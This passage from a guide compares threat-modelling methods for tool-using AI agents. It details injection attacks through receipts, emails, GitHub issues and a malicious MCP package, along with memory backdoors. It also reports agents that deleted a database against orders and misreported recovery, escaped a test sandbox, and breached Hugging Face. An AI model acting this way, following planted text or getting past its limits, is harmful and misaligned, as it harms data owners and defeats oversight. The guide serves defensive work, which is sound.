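The team also has to work out which component enforces the 500-euro rule. Both approval flows run through the agent, so it enforces its own limit, and the payment tool has no independent evidence that anyone approved a payment. The approver's signature from the STRIDE analysis would also stop the agent from exceeding its limit if the payment tool refused every payment above 500 euros that lacked one.

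A more detailed data-flow diagram could have included the server and the keys. The layers are useful here mainly for checking the diagram for omissions, and a team could use them that way even if it did the rest of its analysis with STRIDE.

### A planted note and a payment five weeks later

An invented example that follows one receipt through the layers shows how a cross-layer threat works. A hotel clerk adds hidden text to the receipt, telling the agent to remember that someone has already checked this hotel's bills.

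| Step | Layer | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | An honest employee stays at the hotel and submits the receipt. |
| 2 | 3 | The agent puts the text of the receipt into the prompt. |
| 3 | 1 | The model follows the hidden text and writes a note. |
| 4 | 2 | The memory stores the note: "Bills from this hotel need no checking." |
| 5 | 7 | Five weeks later, the clerk's accomplice on the staff claims 450 euros for a stay that never happened. |
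| 6 | 2 | The agent reads the note back from memory. |
| 7 | 1 | The model accepts the false claim because of the note. |
| 8 | 3 | The agent orders the payment, which needs no approval. |
| 9 | 5 | The log records the payment, but not the note or where it came from. |

The safeguards from the earlier analyses do not stop this attack. The money goes to the claimant's own account, so the payment check passes. The amount is under the limit, and the attack does not involve anyone else's HR record. An investigator reading the log would see an ordinary payment to a real employee.

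The team had already used OWASP's list to identify the planted note (T1) and the unexplained payment (T8), but as separate entries. Linking them raises the possible loss. The PASTA calculation was based on one hidden instruction succeeding each year and producing a single payment of 450 euros. If that instruction instead planted a note that accomplices used once a month for a year, the loss would be 5,400 euros. This is more than the 2,000 euros a year that remained on the staff-records path after the company restricted the HR tool, so the payment risk would now rank above the staff-records risk.

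The team can interrupt the attack in several layers. In layer 2, the session isolation from OWASP's memory playbook would keep the honest employee's note away from the accomplice's claim, although an accomplice who submitted the poisoned receipt personally would get around it. In layer 3, ordinary code could limit notes to a few fixed fields, such as date, amount and type of expense, leaving no room for a false rule. In layer 5, the log could record which notes the agent read before each payment. The log would not prevent the first false payment, but an auditor who found the note after one month could trace every payment it had affected, and the loss would stay at 450 euros.

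### The connection with OWASP

OWASP's description of MAESTRO as an extension of STRIDE is only loosely accurate, because Huang organises his 50 threats by layer and does not map them to STRIDE's six categories. A team could also look for threats in STRIDE's categories, such as spoofing and tampering, within each layer. OWASP advises practitioners to note what MAESTRO adds for agents, whichever method they choose.

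OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (April 2025) uses MAESTRO and applies the agentic threat list to systems in which several agents work together. TrustThink's catalogue entry for the guide, *Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), describes it as combining that list with MAESTRO's layers. The layers show where to look for the listed threats.

*MAESTRO Threat Modeling Process*, from the open GitHub project agentic-threat-modeling, turns the guide into a playbook with ten phases. An analyst reviews the OWASP threats to each layer in turn and considers four features of agents that can make a threat worse: unpredictable output, autonomy, the agent's identity and credentials, and communication between agents. For the expense agent's memory, autonomy matters most, because a false note can lead to a payment that no person sees.

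One case in OWASP's guide to multiple agents is close to the expense agent. agentic-threat-modeling's *Case Studies* summarises it as an expense reimbursement system with one agent, which retrieves documents, uses tools and sends some work to a human reviewer. It has only one agent even though the guide is about multiple agents, while the expense example in OWASP's general threat guide uses several. The project describes its cases as plausible scenarios based on common designs, not reports of real incidents. They can help a team think of threats, but they don't show how often such attacks happen or whether the method finds them.

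The project also outlines a threat model for a similar agent that processes invoices, in agentic-threat-modeling's *MAESTRO for Single-Agent Systems*. It covers all seven layers:

- **Layer 1:** hidden instructions in users' messages and in fields of the company's own records
- **Layer 2:** the accuracy of retrieved documents
- **Layer 3:** access to tools, and checks on what the agent sends them
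- **Layer 4:** cloud servers and their permissions
- **Layer 5:** logs and approvals
- **Layer 6:** credentials and regulations
- **Layer 7:** links to accounting and email systems

The outline also includes a cross-layer threat with no attacker, in which the model invents a figure and passes it to the accounting system.

Adding layers to a list of threats does not fill gaps in the list. Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Extending the OWASP Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide*, find that OWASP's categories cover many attacks but miss several kinds of failure, including unsafe delegation from one agent to another, covert coordination that emerges between agents, and a breakdown in reasoning between an agent that plans a task and one that carries it out. These failures matter little for the expense agent, but they are serious omissions from a guide to multi-agent systems.

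### An Alliance analysis of Google's A2A protocol

The Alliance has published its own MAESTRO analyses. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) examines a standard way for agents to communicate. Idan Habler also co-leads OWASP's work on agentic security, another link between the two organisations.

An agent that uses A2A publishes an Agent Card, a file that describes its skills, its address and how to log in. Another program reads the card and sends the agent a task. Huang and Habler place the protocol in layer 3, its messages in layer 2 and the interaction between agents in layer 7. They describe 14 threats across the seven layers and give two examples of attacks that cross layers.

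In one of the 14, an attacker sets up a server whose Agent Card imitates a trusted company's. Other agents send it private data or accept malicious instructions from it. Huang and Habler suggest ten safeguards, including signatures on the cards, a public register of genuine cards and decoy servers to study attackers. In one cross-layer example, an attacker steals an agent's credentials in layer 6 and uses them to send malicious messages through the protocol in layer 3.

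The analysis gives developers a thorough list of things to check. But it covers a protocol rather than a particular company's system, so it can't show what an attack would cost or which of the ten safeguards to adopt first. Huang calls his similar work on the Responses API a theoretical exercise. Nobody attacked a running system in either case to test whether the predicted threats were real or whether the method had missed any.

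### Which layer owns the tools?

MAESTRO is least clear about where to place tools, the most important components of a tool-using agent. Huang's original list puts tool misuse in layer 7, but his Responses API analysis, published the following month, puts both the tools and their misuse in layer 3. ai-blackteam's *CSA MAESTRO* gives tools their own layer, layer 4, which Huang uses for deployment and infrastructure.

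This could cause trouble if a company gives each layer to a different team. The team responsible for the agent's software and the team that manages outside services might each assume that the payment tool belongs to the other. The playbook from agentic-threat-modeling sensibly puts tool definitions and MCP servers in layer 3 and external services in layer 7. For the expense agent, the payment tool and its description would then be in layer 3, and the bank that carries out the payment would be in layer 7. A company should still name one person responsible for each tool from end to end.

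Other descriptions of the framework add to the confusion by numbering the layers differently. Layer 6 is security and compliance in Huang's version, but evaluation and observability in Gamut's. ai-era's *CSA MAESTRO / CSA Agentic Trust Framework* also puts observability there, and moves data to layer 1. Kumar's *MAESTRO* lists orchestration sixth and omits security and compliance. Huang isn't responsible for the other versions, and none of them has the Alliance's authority. But a company may receive a consultant's report based on one of them, so it is safer to refer to layers by name than by number.

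### Repeated threats and uneven ratings

The same threats appear in several layers. Denial of service is in four of Huang's seven layers, and copying a model is in three. In the A2A analysis, malicious content in a message appears under layers 1, 2 and 3, and the attacker does much the same thing each time.

Some of this repetition is useful, because each layer offers different defences. Huang and Habler recommend countering malicious messages by checking the model's output in layer 1, tracking where data came from in layer 2 and signing messages in layer 3. But the repetition also makes the number of findings a poor measure of risk, as it does with OWASP's list. In the ten-phase process, the analyst therefore merges duplicates before setting final ratings. The planted note in the expense agent would become one finding with safeguards in three layers.

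Ratings are a bigger weakness. Huang tells teams to use a risk matrix, which combines likelihood and impact into a single rating, but he does not define the levels, so his own ratings vary. The table shows this with three threats from the Responses API analysis, all with medium likelihood and "potentially high" impact.

| Threat | Layer | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstructing the model or its training data through repeated queries | 1 | Medium |
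| Attacks on monitoring, rated as a group | 5 | Medium-high |
| Unauthorised use of tools | 3 | High |

Huang may have had good reasons for treating them differently, but the published inputs do not explain the results. The ratings also do little to distinguish the threats. In the A2A analysis, nine of the 13 rated threats are "high", and another has no rating.

The ten-phase process defines four levels of severity and four of likelihood. It also ranks safeguards by multiplying severity, likelihood and the gap in existing protection, then dividing by cost. This makes ratings more consistent, but it can't provide the missing facts about a company's losses. For the expense agent, stolen payments and leaked staff records could both be rated "high", even though one leak costs more than 200 times as much as one payment.

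### Is it too heavy for one agent?

Huang designed MAESTRO with groups of agents in mind, and a small team may reasonably doubt that it needs seven layers and 50 threats for one agent. Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely* answers the expected complaint that MAESTRO is "yet another framework" by arguing that agents have gaps that older methods do not address. The article is not an independent defence, since it was written by a self-described friend of Huang who has contributed to his books.

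The single-agent guidance from the agentic-threat-modeling project offers a better answer, which is to keep all seven layers but do less work in some of them. Layer 7 still includes users and outside services, but not other agents. The team can skip poisoned messages between agents, collusion and most problems of keeping several agents' records consistent. It should use the time saved to examine the model, the tools and the agent's permissions. The project estimates that listing possible attackers takes 15 to 30 minutes for one agent and one to two hours for a group.

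The guidance adds, however, that problems with shared data can return if one agent handles many requests at the same time. For instance, two copies of the expense agent might process the same claim at once and both order a payment before either has recorded it. The unique claim number from the STRIDE analysis would prevent the second payment.

For teams with even less time, agentic-threat-modeling's *Quickstart* has a 30-minute version. The team spends five minutes each on the business context, the layers, the trust boundaries and some quick safeguards, and ten minutes on the main threats. The project recommends these times but presents no trial showing what a team finds or misses in half an hour.

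The shortcuts can also remove a relevant attack pattern. The full process has seven patterns for cross-layer attacks, and the single-agent guidance keeps four. In one of the dropped patterns, poisoned data leads to a harmful action by the agent, and the attack then spreads to other systems. The first two steps match the planted note almost exactly. A team might still find the note through one of the remaining patterns, in which a model's false claim enters the data store and leads to misuse of a tool, but the team would have to realise that the false claim could come from a receipt.

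Threat numbers can also confuse teams that use this project's material alongside OWASP's. According to agentic-threat-modeling, its numbers from T16 upwards are its own, so its T16 and T17 may not be the same threats as OWASP's.

### Version 2

On 22 June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance released a new version of MAESTRO for open peer review. *MAESTRO v2* (2026) expands the framework from seven layers to ten and groups them into three domains. The structure comes from the Alliance's reference architecture for AI agents, described in *AI Agents* (2026), released the same day.

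The Alliance's public summaries name the domains but not the ten individual layers, so the last column of this table is an inference from the names of the domains.

| Domain in version 2 | Layers | Probable source in version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, Intelligence, and Knowledge | 1–3 | Deployment and infrastructure; foundation models; data operations |
| Agency, Environment, and Execution | 4–7 | Agent frameworks; agent ecosystem |
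| Governance and Accountability | 8–10 | Evaluation and observability; security and compliance |

If this is right, infrastructure has moved down into the same group as models and data, and monitoring is now grouped with security among the controls that cut across the system. The middle domain has four layers to cover what took about two in version 1. One of the four could be a separate layer for tools, which would settle who owns them, but the summaries do not show whether the Alliance has added one.

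The draft also introduces a "Trust Control Plane", a central set of controls for governance, safety, monitoring and identity, which the layers enforce. For the expense agent, this might mean that every payment order passes through an external check that confirms the agent's identity and looks for the approver's signature. The earlier analyses put similar checks in the payment tool. A central check would be easier to manage across many tools, but it would be a more valuable target for an attacker.

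The reference architecture goes beyond MAESTRO by linking its layers to the OWASP Agentic Top 10, the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix and NIST's work on agent standards. It also has a separate threat model for each type of agent and a six-level scale for judging how mature an organisation's security is. A team that finished a version 2 analysis would therefore have a more direct route from a threat to a control than Huang provided in 2025.

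In late September 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance still tagged version 2 as open for peer review. Most of the published guidance is older and uses seven layers. OWASP's guide to multi-agent systems came out 14 months before the draft, the playbook based on it cites the February 2025 framework, and Kumar's article still listed seven layers after an update in June 2026. Until the Alliance finishes version 2, a team with a deadline should use version 1 and write the version number on its threat model. Otherwise, readers will not know whether a threat under "layer 4" concerns the company's servers or the way its agent acts.

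## Where each method leaves gaps for agents that use tools

Real incidents are a harder test of the four methods than the expense agent, because an invented example can fail only in the ways its author has thought of. Six problems stand out for agents that use tools. The model may read data as instructions, or combine permitted tools to reach a forbidden result. Its memory may carry false content into later sessions, and its tools may change after the review. The agent may do harm with no outside attacker. It may also delegate work to other agents that trust it too readily.

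A method can help with such a problem by naming it in its published material, or by having a procedure that leads an analyst to where it could occur in a particular system. A method that does neither may still have a category that fits the threat once somebody has thought of it. Judging the methods after an incident makes them all look better than they would have beforehand, because anyone who knows how an attack worked can find a category for it.

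### Data read as instructions

In 2025, an outsider could use indirect prompt injection against Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email and files. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs called their attack EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how it worked:

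1. The attacker emails an employee. The message looks like ordinary business but contains instructions for Copilot.
2. Later, the employee asks Copilot a question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents.
3. Copilot follows the instructions and adds an image to its answer. The image's web address contains confidential text from the documents.
4. The employee's program loads the image automatically, which sends the address, and the text inside it, to the attacker.

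The attack got past three of Microsoft's defences. The email passed a filter for injected instructions because it read like a request to a human colleague. A second filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it missed links written in an unusual way. The third defence allowed images to load only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch an outside address on request. None of the three limited what Copilot could read while an outsider's email was in its prompt.

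Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025, a month before the flaw was published, and said it had no evidence of real attacks. Reddy and Gujral also report no victims, but they call it the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a similar Copilot flaw from February 2024, in which a phishing email made the assistant search the inbox and hide what it found in a link. Unlike EchoLeak, that attack needed the employee to click the link.

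STRIDE could miss this leak, even though the email crosses a trust boundary and the result is information disclosure. Nobody altered the email, Copilot had permission to read the documents, and the employee who received the answer could already see everything in it. The leak began only when a program displayed the answer. A PASTA team could have tested the whole path in stage 6, but only if someone had suggested it in stage 4.

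OWASP's lists include the problem, but Reddy and Gujral match EchoLeak's steps to five different entries in an older edition of the LLM Top 10, including excessive agency and overreliance. A team could have worked on all five without noticing that they formed a single attack. MAESTRO best shows where the danger enters, because a team would put the mailbox in the data layer, where Huang lists malicious content in retrieved documents. It is harder to find how the data gets out, because few people would think to list automatic image loading in any layer.

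Text can also steer an agent without containing an instruction, and a filter for hidden commands would not catch it. Bishop Fox gives the example of an airline that moves part of its ticket price into fees, so that an agent looking for the cheapest flight picks a more expensive one.

### Permitted tools, forbidden result

Because an agent chooses its steps while it runs, it can join permissions that are harmless separately into something nobody intended.

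GitHub, a site where developers store code, offers an MCP server that lets an agent work on a user's projects. Anyone can post a problem report, called an issue, on a public project. In *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), two researchers at the security company Invariant Labs planted instructions in an issue on a test project, then asked an agent running Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues. The agent fetched details from the same user's private projects, including the user's salary and plans to move to South America, and published them in the public one.

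Every part worked as designed, and heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the demonstration used no bug in the server. The agent could see the private projects because it worked through the user's account. By default, the program running the agent asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs says many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching.

In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, a post about the demonstration, Willison calls the combination that makes such an attack possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send data out. The expense agent has all three, because its HR tool gives it access to private data, incoming claims can contain malicious instructions, and its replies can send data out. Removing any one of them would stop the attack.

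STRIDE has no step for finding such combinations. On the expense agent's diagram, six flows enter the agent and seven leave it. Any incoming flow may influence any outgoing flow, which makes 6 × 7 = 42 combinations, but the per-element table covers the 13 flows one at a time. Most of the 42 combinations are harmless. A team could start with claims that influence a reply (flow 1 to flow 2) or a payment (flow 1 to flow 12).

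PASTA does better here than on the other five problems. A team that has named a leak of staff records as its worst loss can work backwards to the steps that would cause it, even if nobody has heard of the GitHub case. OWASP lists tool misuse and warns about chained tools, but leaves the team to find the chains. MAESTRO also lists tool misuse, but Huang's brief advice on cross-layer threats would not help a team trace the GitHub attack, which starts with an outsider in layer 7 and passes through stored data, tools and the model.

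### Memory that carries false content forward

Memory lets an attack happen in two steps, a write and a later read, as with the hotel's planted note. An analyst who examines one session at a time may see nothing unusual in either step.

Much of the evidence about deliberate attacks on memory comes from experiments. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, a single-author preprint by Matsuoka (2026), cites work in which researchers gave unmodified models hidden, triggerable behaviour by planting records in memory or document stores. Matsuoka also describes a scenario in which someone puts a dormant rule in memory that many agents share. Months later, an ordinary-looking email activates the rule, and the agents delete every file and backup they can reach. The person who sends the email need not be the one who planted the rule. Deleting the email or replacing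 the model would leave the rule in place. Matsuoka had found no public report of the complete sequence by 5 August 2026, and he warns against treating evidence for individual steps as evidence for the whole attack.

In the summer of 2026, agents that the AI company OpenAI was testing misled one another with mistaken notes. They left the notes in a shared store that OpenAI had provided for software packages, not as a memory. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), some agents had read a public description of their test and posted a warning that the right answer alone might not earn a pass. The warning was false for OpenAI's version of the test, though nobody had planted the error. Most of the agents already had the right answer, yet many kept attacking another company's systems to meet a requirement that did not exist.

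OWASP's memory poisoning category (T1) also covers attacks that exploit forgetting. An attacker spreads a request over several sessions, so that the agent no longer remembers the earlier steps and fails to recognise an attempt to gain administrator rights.

STRIDE's procedure draws attention away from this problem because it gives the expense agent's memory flows low priority. PASTA offers nothing specific to it. OWASP handles it best because its decision path includes a direct question about stored memory, and answering "yes" leads to T1. MAESTRO directs the team to the memory store and names poisoned data, but the team has to work out how the data got there and what it will affect.

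### Tools that change after the review

After a team reviews a tool, the agent may use a different version of it. The tools in the GitHub demonstration had not changed, but the postmark-mcp package shows what can happen when a tool does.

Postmark, a company that delivers email for other businesses, says an impostor published the package under its name on npm, a public library of software. For 15 versions, the package sent emails as users expected. Version 1.0.16 also secretly sent a copy of every email to an outside server. Koi, the security company that found the change, says it took one line of code. The agents had no way to notice, because the tool still reported each message as sent.

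ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) says the package appeared on 15 September 2025 and the malicious version on 17 September. If those dates are right, the clean versions lasted only about two days, although Koi presents the case as a warning about tools that work harmlessly for months. Koi also estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day went to the attacker. That estimate is mostly guesswork, because it starts from 1,500 downloads a week and assumes that a fifth were in active use, each at an organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day.

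Approval can go out of date in the same way. Datadog Security Labs' *npm supply chain attacks, Amazon Bedrock security, and MCP vulnerabilities* describes a flaw that researchers at the security company Check Point found in Cursor, a code editor with an AI agent. Once a user had approved a harmless rules file, an attacker could replace its contents with a malicious command and the editor would not ask again, because the approval was in effect tied to the file's name. A safer design would record a fingerprint of the contents and ask again whenever it changed.

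The STRIDE table gives the same candidates before and after such a change, because the diagram looks the same. PASTA's second stage lists outside dependencies, which at least draws attention to the supplier. OWASP names protocol abuse (T16) and supply-chain compromise (T17). MAESTRO lists compromised libraries, and its instructions include updating the threat model as the system changes. But a company whose software fetched the new version of postmark-mcp automatically would have changed nothing itself, and might not have known there was anything to review.

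### Harm without an outside attacker

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing an AI agent from Replit, whose tools let people build software by describing it. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025), although Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr, the community he founded, says he and his colleagues warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as text in a prompt, and the agent could still delete live data.

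The agent told Lemkin that it had "panicked" and that he could not restore the data. He did restore it, which is a good reason to distrust the rest of the agent's explanation. Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts, although Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable.

A year later, OpenAI's agents did harm on a much larger scale. The company was measuring how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability. The agents had no approved route to the internet, but they could download software packages through an internal service. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence:

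- **May:** Agents working on separate tasks began leaving each other notes in the package service, and some used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this.
- **27 June:** Staff investigated a security alert and decided that they need not stop the test.
- **4 to 7 July:** The service broke down under the agents' activity. OpenAI closed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing.
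- **8 to 13 July:** Agents set up a new message board and found another way out. Using login details that other people had left exposed online, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- **19 and 20 July:** OpenAI noticed suspicious activity and connected it with the break-in.

The agents attacked Hugging Face while looking for answers to their test, though nobody had told them to attack it. They rarely gave up. OpenAI says its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board during the break-in.

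Most of this account comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. It asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, for an independent analysis, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI limited them to events from 7 to 13 July. Their analysis therefore doesn't cover the earlier signs of trouble that OpenAI missed, which Axios describes in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI also says its production safeguards can cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure in this test by more than a hundredfold, a figure it measured after the incident.

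STRIDE can classify the effects, since deleting a database is tampering and breaking out of a test environment is elevation of privilege, but its categories don't suggest that the company's own software might do either by itself. PASTA's first stage would have identified the live database as critical to Lemkin, but in the later stages analysts look for an attacker.

OWASP lists misaligned behaviour as a threat (T7) but defines it inconsistently, in one place as arising without malicious input and in another as including prompt injection attacks. Huang's original MAESTRO list is mainly about attackers. Later guidance covers misaligned behaviour better. The agentic-threat-modeling playbook considers autonomy and unpredictable output, and Bishop Fox uses MAESTRO's layer 7 for an agent that misunderstands a request.

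### Agents that delegate to one another

When one agent gives a task to another, the second agent may receive only the request. It then can't tell whether the request came from an employee, a hotel's receipt or a mistake by the first agent, and it does the work with its own privileges.

Suppose the company splits the expense agent in two, so that one agent reads claims and the other pays them. The paying agent never opens a receipt, but a hidden instruction can still reach it if the reading agent writes its requests in free text. If the reading agent can send only a claim number and an amount, it can't pass the instruction on, although the amount may still be wrong.

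The OpenAI incident is the nearest documented case, though these agents improvised their cooperation and nobody had assigned them roles. They divided the work and did not consistently distrust goals from other agents. In one exchange OpenAI describes, an agent paused after recognising that running its code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

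A compromised agent with no dangerous tools can also pass a malicious message to one that has them, as Matsuoka points out. As an invented example, suppose a system has reading agents and acting agents, and each compromised agent compromises an average of 0.6 more of its own type and 0.5 of the other. The spread would die out within either type alone, because 0.6 is less than one, but across both types each compromised agent compromises an average of 1.1 others, so the number grows. In Matsuoka's own example, which also uses assumed figures, the growth factor is 1.092, and isolating agents from outside messages and limiting what they store reduces it to 0.381.

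A STRIDE team would draw two processes and check that messages between them are genuine and unaltered, but a genuine message can still contain a bad request. PASTA adds no guidance. OWASP has a question about multiple agents that leads to threats T12, T13 and T14, although Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt found that OWASP's separate guide to multi-agent systems omits unsafe delegation. MAESTRO was made for groups of agents, and its ecosystem layer directs the analyst to them.

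### Names, places and paths

The table gives the verdict for each method. "Neither" means that the method does not name the problem or lead to it.

| Problem | STRIDE | PASTA | OWASP | MAESTRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data read as instructions | Neither; fits elevation of privilege | Neither; fits an attack tree | Names | Names; leads to where the text enters |
| Permitted tools, forbidden result | Neither; covers one flow at a time | Leads, if the team starts from the loss | Names | Names |
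| Memory carrying false content | Neither; gives memory low priority | Neither | Names and leads | Names; leads to the store |
| Tools that change | Neither | Leads to the supplier, but not to the change | Names; leads to the tools, but not to the change | Names; tells teams to update, but not when |
| Harm without an outside attacker | Neither; has room for the effects | Neither; identifies the possible loss | Names | Names, mainly in later guidance |
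| Agents that delegate | Neither; checks that messages are genuine | Neither | Names in part; leads | Names and leads |

STRIDE and PASTA can cover nearly all of these threats but seldom remind an analyst of them, because both methods are so broad. "Elevation of privilege", for example, covers both a hidden instruction in a receipt and a stolen administrator password, so the analyst has to think of the specific example. OWASP's lists give plenty of examples but don't show where each threat could arise in a particular company's system.

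MAESTRO assigns threats to layers, which splits an attack that crosses several layers into separate parts. The choice of layer can also be disputed. Bishop Fox places an agent with too many permissions in layer 6 in one example and in layer 4 in the next. Among the four methods, only PASTA's attack trees are designed to record a whole attack path, and the analyst has to fill them in from scratch.

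### Drawing a system before it runs

All four methods require that someone can describe the system in advance. The incidents show three ways that description can be wrong, one of which is much harder to fix than the others.

SaaStr says it never occurred to Lemkin's team that the preview and development versions of its system shared a single database. A diagram based on the team's understanding would have shown a separation that did not exist. Testing the real connections, for instance by trying to reach live data from the development environment, would catch this mistake.

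A diagram of a system that used postmark-mcp could have been accurate until the update. A company can pin the version it uses and refuse any new one until someone has reviewed it. This is ordinary practice and it works, although it delays security fixes as well as malicious changes.

OpenAI's problem was different because it knew about all the important components. It had set up the test environment and the package service, and had given many agents the same login to the service. Its diagram would have left out the new way the agents used them. A cautious analyst could have predicted the message board by drawing a line between any two agents that can write to and read from the same store. But after OpenAI's repairs, the agents put messages in folder names and reached the internet through a flaw nobody knew about. An analyst who tried to draw every such possibility would connect everything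 to everything, and the diagram would no longer help anyone decide where to look.

A data-flow diagram shows how a system's designers intend its parts to work together, but an agent may use those parts in any way its tools allow. OpenAI concludes that a team may miss attack paths when it assesses weaknesses separately, and recommends using AI agents to keep testing whether the most important protections still hold. Such tests can find paths missing from the diagram, but finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

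### Treating the agent as a possible insider

One response is to treat the agent like an employee who might turn against the company. When introducing its MAESTRO v2 draft, the Cloud Security Alliance describes compromised agents as "embedded insider threats" that have valid credentials and work at machine speed. Limiting this to compromised agents is too narrow, because nobody had compromised OpenAI's agents. Bishop Fox reports a broader practice of suspecting in-house agents from the start, which fits the evidence better.

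This assumption closes some of the gaps in STRIDE and PASTA with little extra work. A STRIDE team draws a trust boundary around the agent and examines every flow that crosses it, while a PASTA team has an additional attacker to study in stage 4.

It also lets the team borrow rules that companies already use against fraud. Accountants separate duties so that no one person approves a payment, makes it and records it. The expense agent breaks this rule because it judges the claim, orders the payment and writes the log. If the payment tool kept its own record that the agent could not change, an auditor could compare that record with the agent's log.

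The comparison with employees has limits. A company can usually assume that most of its staff are honest on any given day, but copies of one agent share the same weaknesses and may all fail together, as Matsuoka stresses. Requiring two copies of the same model to agree is therefore a much weaker safeguard than requiring two employees to agree. Looking for bad intentions can also distract a team from honest errors. Lemkin, for example, needed a database that the agent could not delete, whatever its reasons.

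### Modelling permissions instead of flows

Another approach is to list what the agent can read, who could have written it, and what the agent can change or send, then look for dangerous combinations, such as Willison's three abilities. The team doesn't have to predict the order of events, because the result stays valid whatever order the agent chooses.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule of this kind for GitHub that limits an agent to one project per session. An agent that had opened the public project could not then read a private one, so the attack would fail even if the model followed every hidden instruction. The rule would also block legitimate tasks that involve two projects. Invariant Labs sells software that enforces such rules, but the reasoning behind them applies without it. The rule works only if sessions are kept separate, and an agent with long-term memory could carry private data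 from one session into the next.

Permissions are also harder to list than they seem. Copilot had no tool for sending email, yet it could send data by putting an image in its answer. OpenAI gave its agents access to software packages, which turned out to let them send messages. A permission model therefore depends on the team knowing about such side effects, which people tend to discover after an attack.

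### Limiting what the agent can reach

The most robust approach is to limit what an agent can access rather than try to predict what it will do. After the deletion, Replit separated development data from live data. According to its current documentation, changes in the project editor do not directly modify the live database. That separation would have protected Lemkin's records whether the agent had misinterpreted his instructions, acted erratically or followed a hidden instruction.

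Matsuoka decides where limits belong by looking for a cut set, a group of safeguards that together block every route to a loss. For the expense agent, filtering images out of replies is not a cut set against a leak of staff records, because the agent could put the records in plain text. Restricting the HR tool to the claimant's own record comes much closer, although older notes in memory might still contain other people's details. Matsuoka's general recommendations include having something outside the agent check its actions and keeping backups that the agent can't touch. He derives them from a model of how attacks combine, so they still need testing in practice.

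OpenAI's agents were already inside a restricted environment, which is the strongest evidence against relying on a single limit. Most useful agents need at least one opening, and theirs was the package service. OpenAI now argues for several overlapping, independent controls. Two barriers that each fail against one attack in ten will both fail against only one in a hundred if their failures are independent, but against one in ten if the same stolen login opens both.

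Limits can also keep an agent from doing its job. During its response, OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing network access from the affected research environment and later removed the package service completely. An expense agent under similar restrictions could not look up an employee or pay anyone.

Limits also can't prevent harm from actions they allow. If the expense agent misreads the policy and pays for a meal the rules exclude, the payment still passes every check. The company can cap what such mistakes cost and have someone review a sample of paid claims, but it can't block these mistakes without also blocking payments it wants the agent to make.

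## Rating threats and turning them into controls that can be audited

A team that decides to restrict its agent's HR tool still has to rank that job against others and get someone to build and maintain the restriction. Auditors and customers may also want proof that it works. Each threat on the list therefore needs a rating, a control (a safeguard against it), an owner and evidence that the control works.

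### Likelihood times impact

In a simple risk matrix, the team multiplies a level for likelihood by a level for impact. Suppose the expense agent's team uses these invented levels:

| Level | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than once in ten years | Under 1,000 euros |
| 2 | At least once in ten years, but less than once a year | 1,000 to 50,000 euros |
| 3 | Once a year or more | Over 50,000 euros |

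The next table applies them to threats from the earlier analyses, using the same invented losses.

| Threat | How often, and at what cost | Expected loss a year | Matrix score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen payment | Once a year, 450 euros | 450 euros | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Leaked staff records | 0.4 times a year, 100,000 euros | 40,000 euros | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Leaked staff records, with the HR tool restricted | 0.02 times a year, 100,000 euros | 2,000 euros | 1 × 3 = 3 |
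| Planted note, counted by payment | 12 times a year, 450 euros | 5,400 euros | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Planted note, counted as one fraud | Once a year, 5,400 euros | 5,400 euros | 3 × 2 = 6 |

The leak costs 89 times as much as the stolen payment, but its score is only twice as high. The levels are ranks, and multiplying them treats level 3 as three times level 1, when it may really be hundreds of times level 1.

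The last two rows describe the same fraud. If the team counts each payment separately, the planted note ties with the stolen payment. If it counts the whole year's payments as one fraud, the note ties with a leak that costs more than seven times as much. Narrower levels would reduce this effect but not remove it.

A matrix is still useful when nobody can estimate more precisely than "rare" or "expensive". The team should define the matrix's levels in years and euros, as here, so that two people rating the same threat are likely to agree. A team that already has figures for frequency and loss can skip the matrix and rank threats by expected loss.

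### OWASP's scoring system for agents

Security teams often rate software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a severity from 0 to 10. OWASP's Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) takes a CVSS score and raises it according to what the agent can do. The latest version found is 0.8, dated 19 March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026).

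OWASP illustrates the reasoning with SQL injection. The flaw is dangerous in a passive reporting tool, but worse in an agent that can read the database, interpret what it finds and email it to a competitor. The calculation has two parts:

- **Uplift** = (10 − CVSS score) × (sum of ten factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- **AIVSS score** = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

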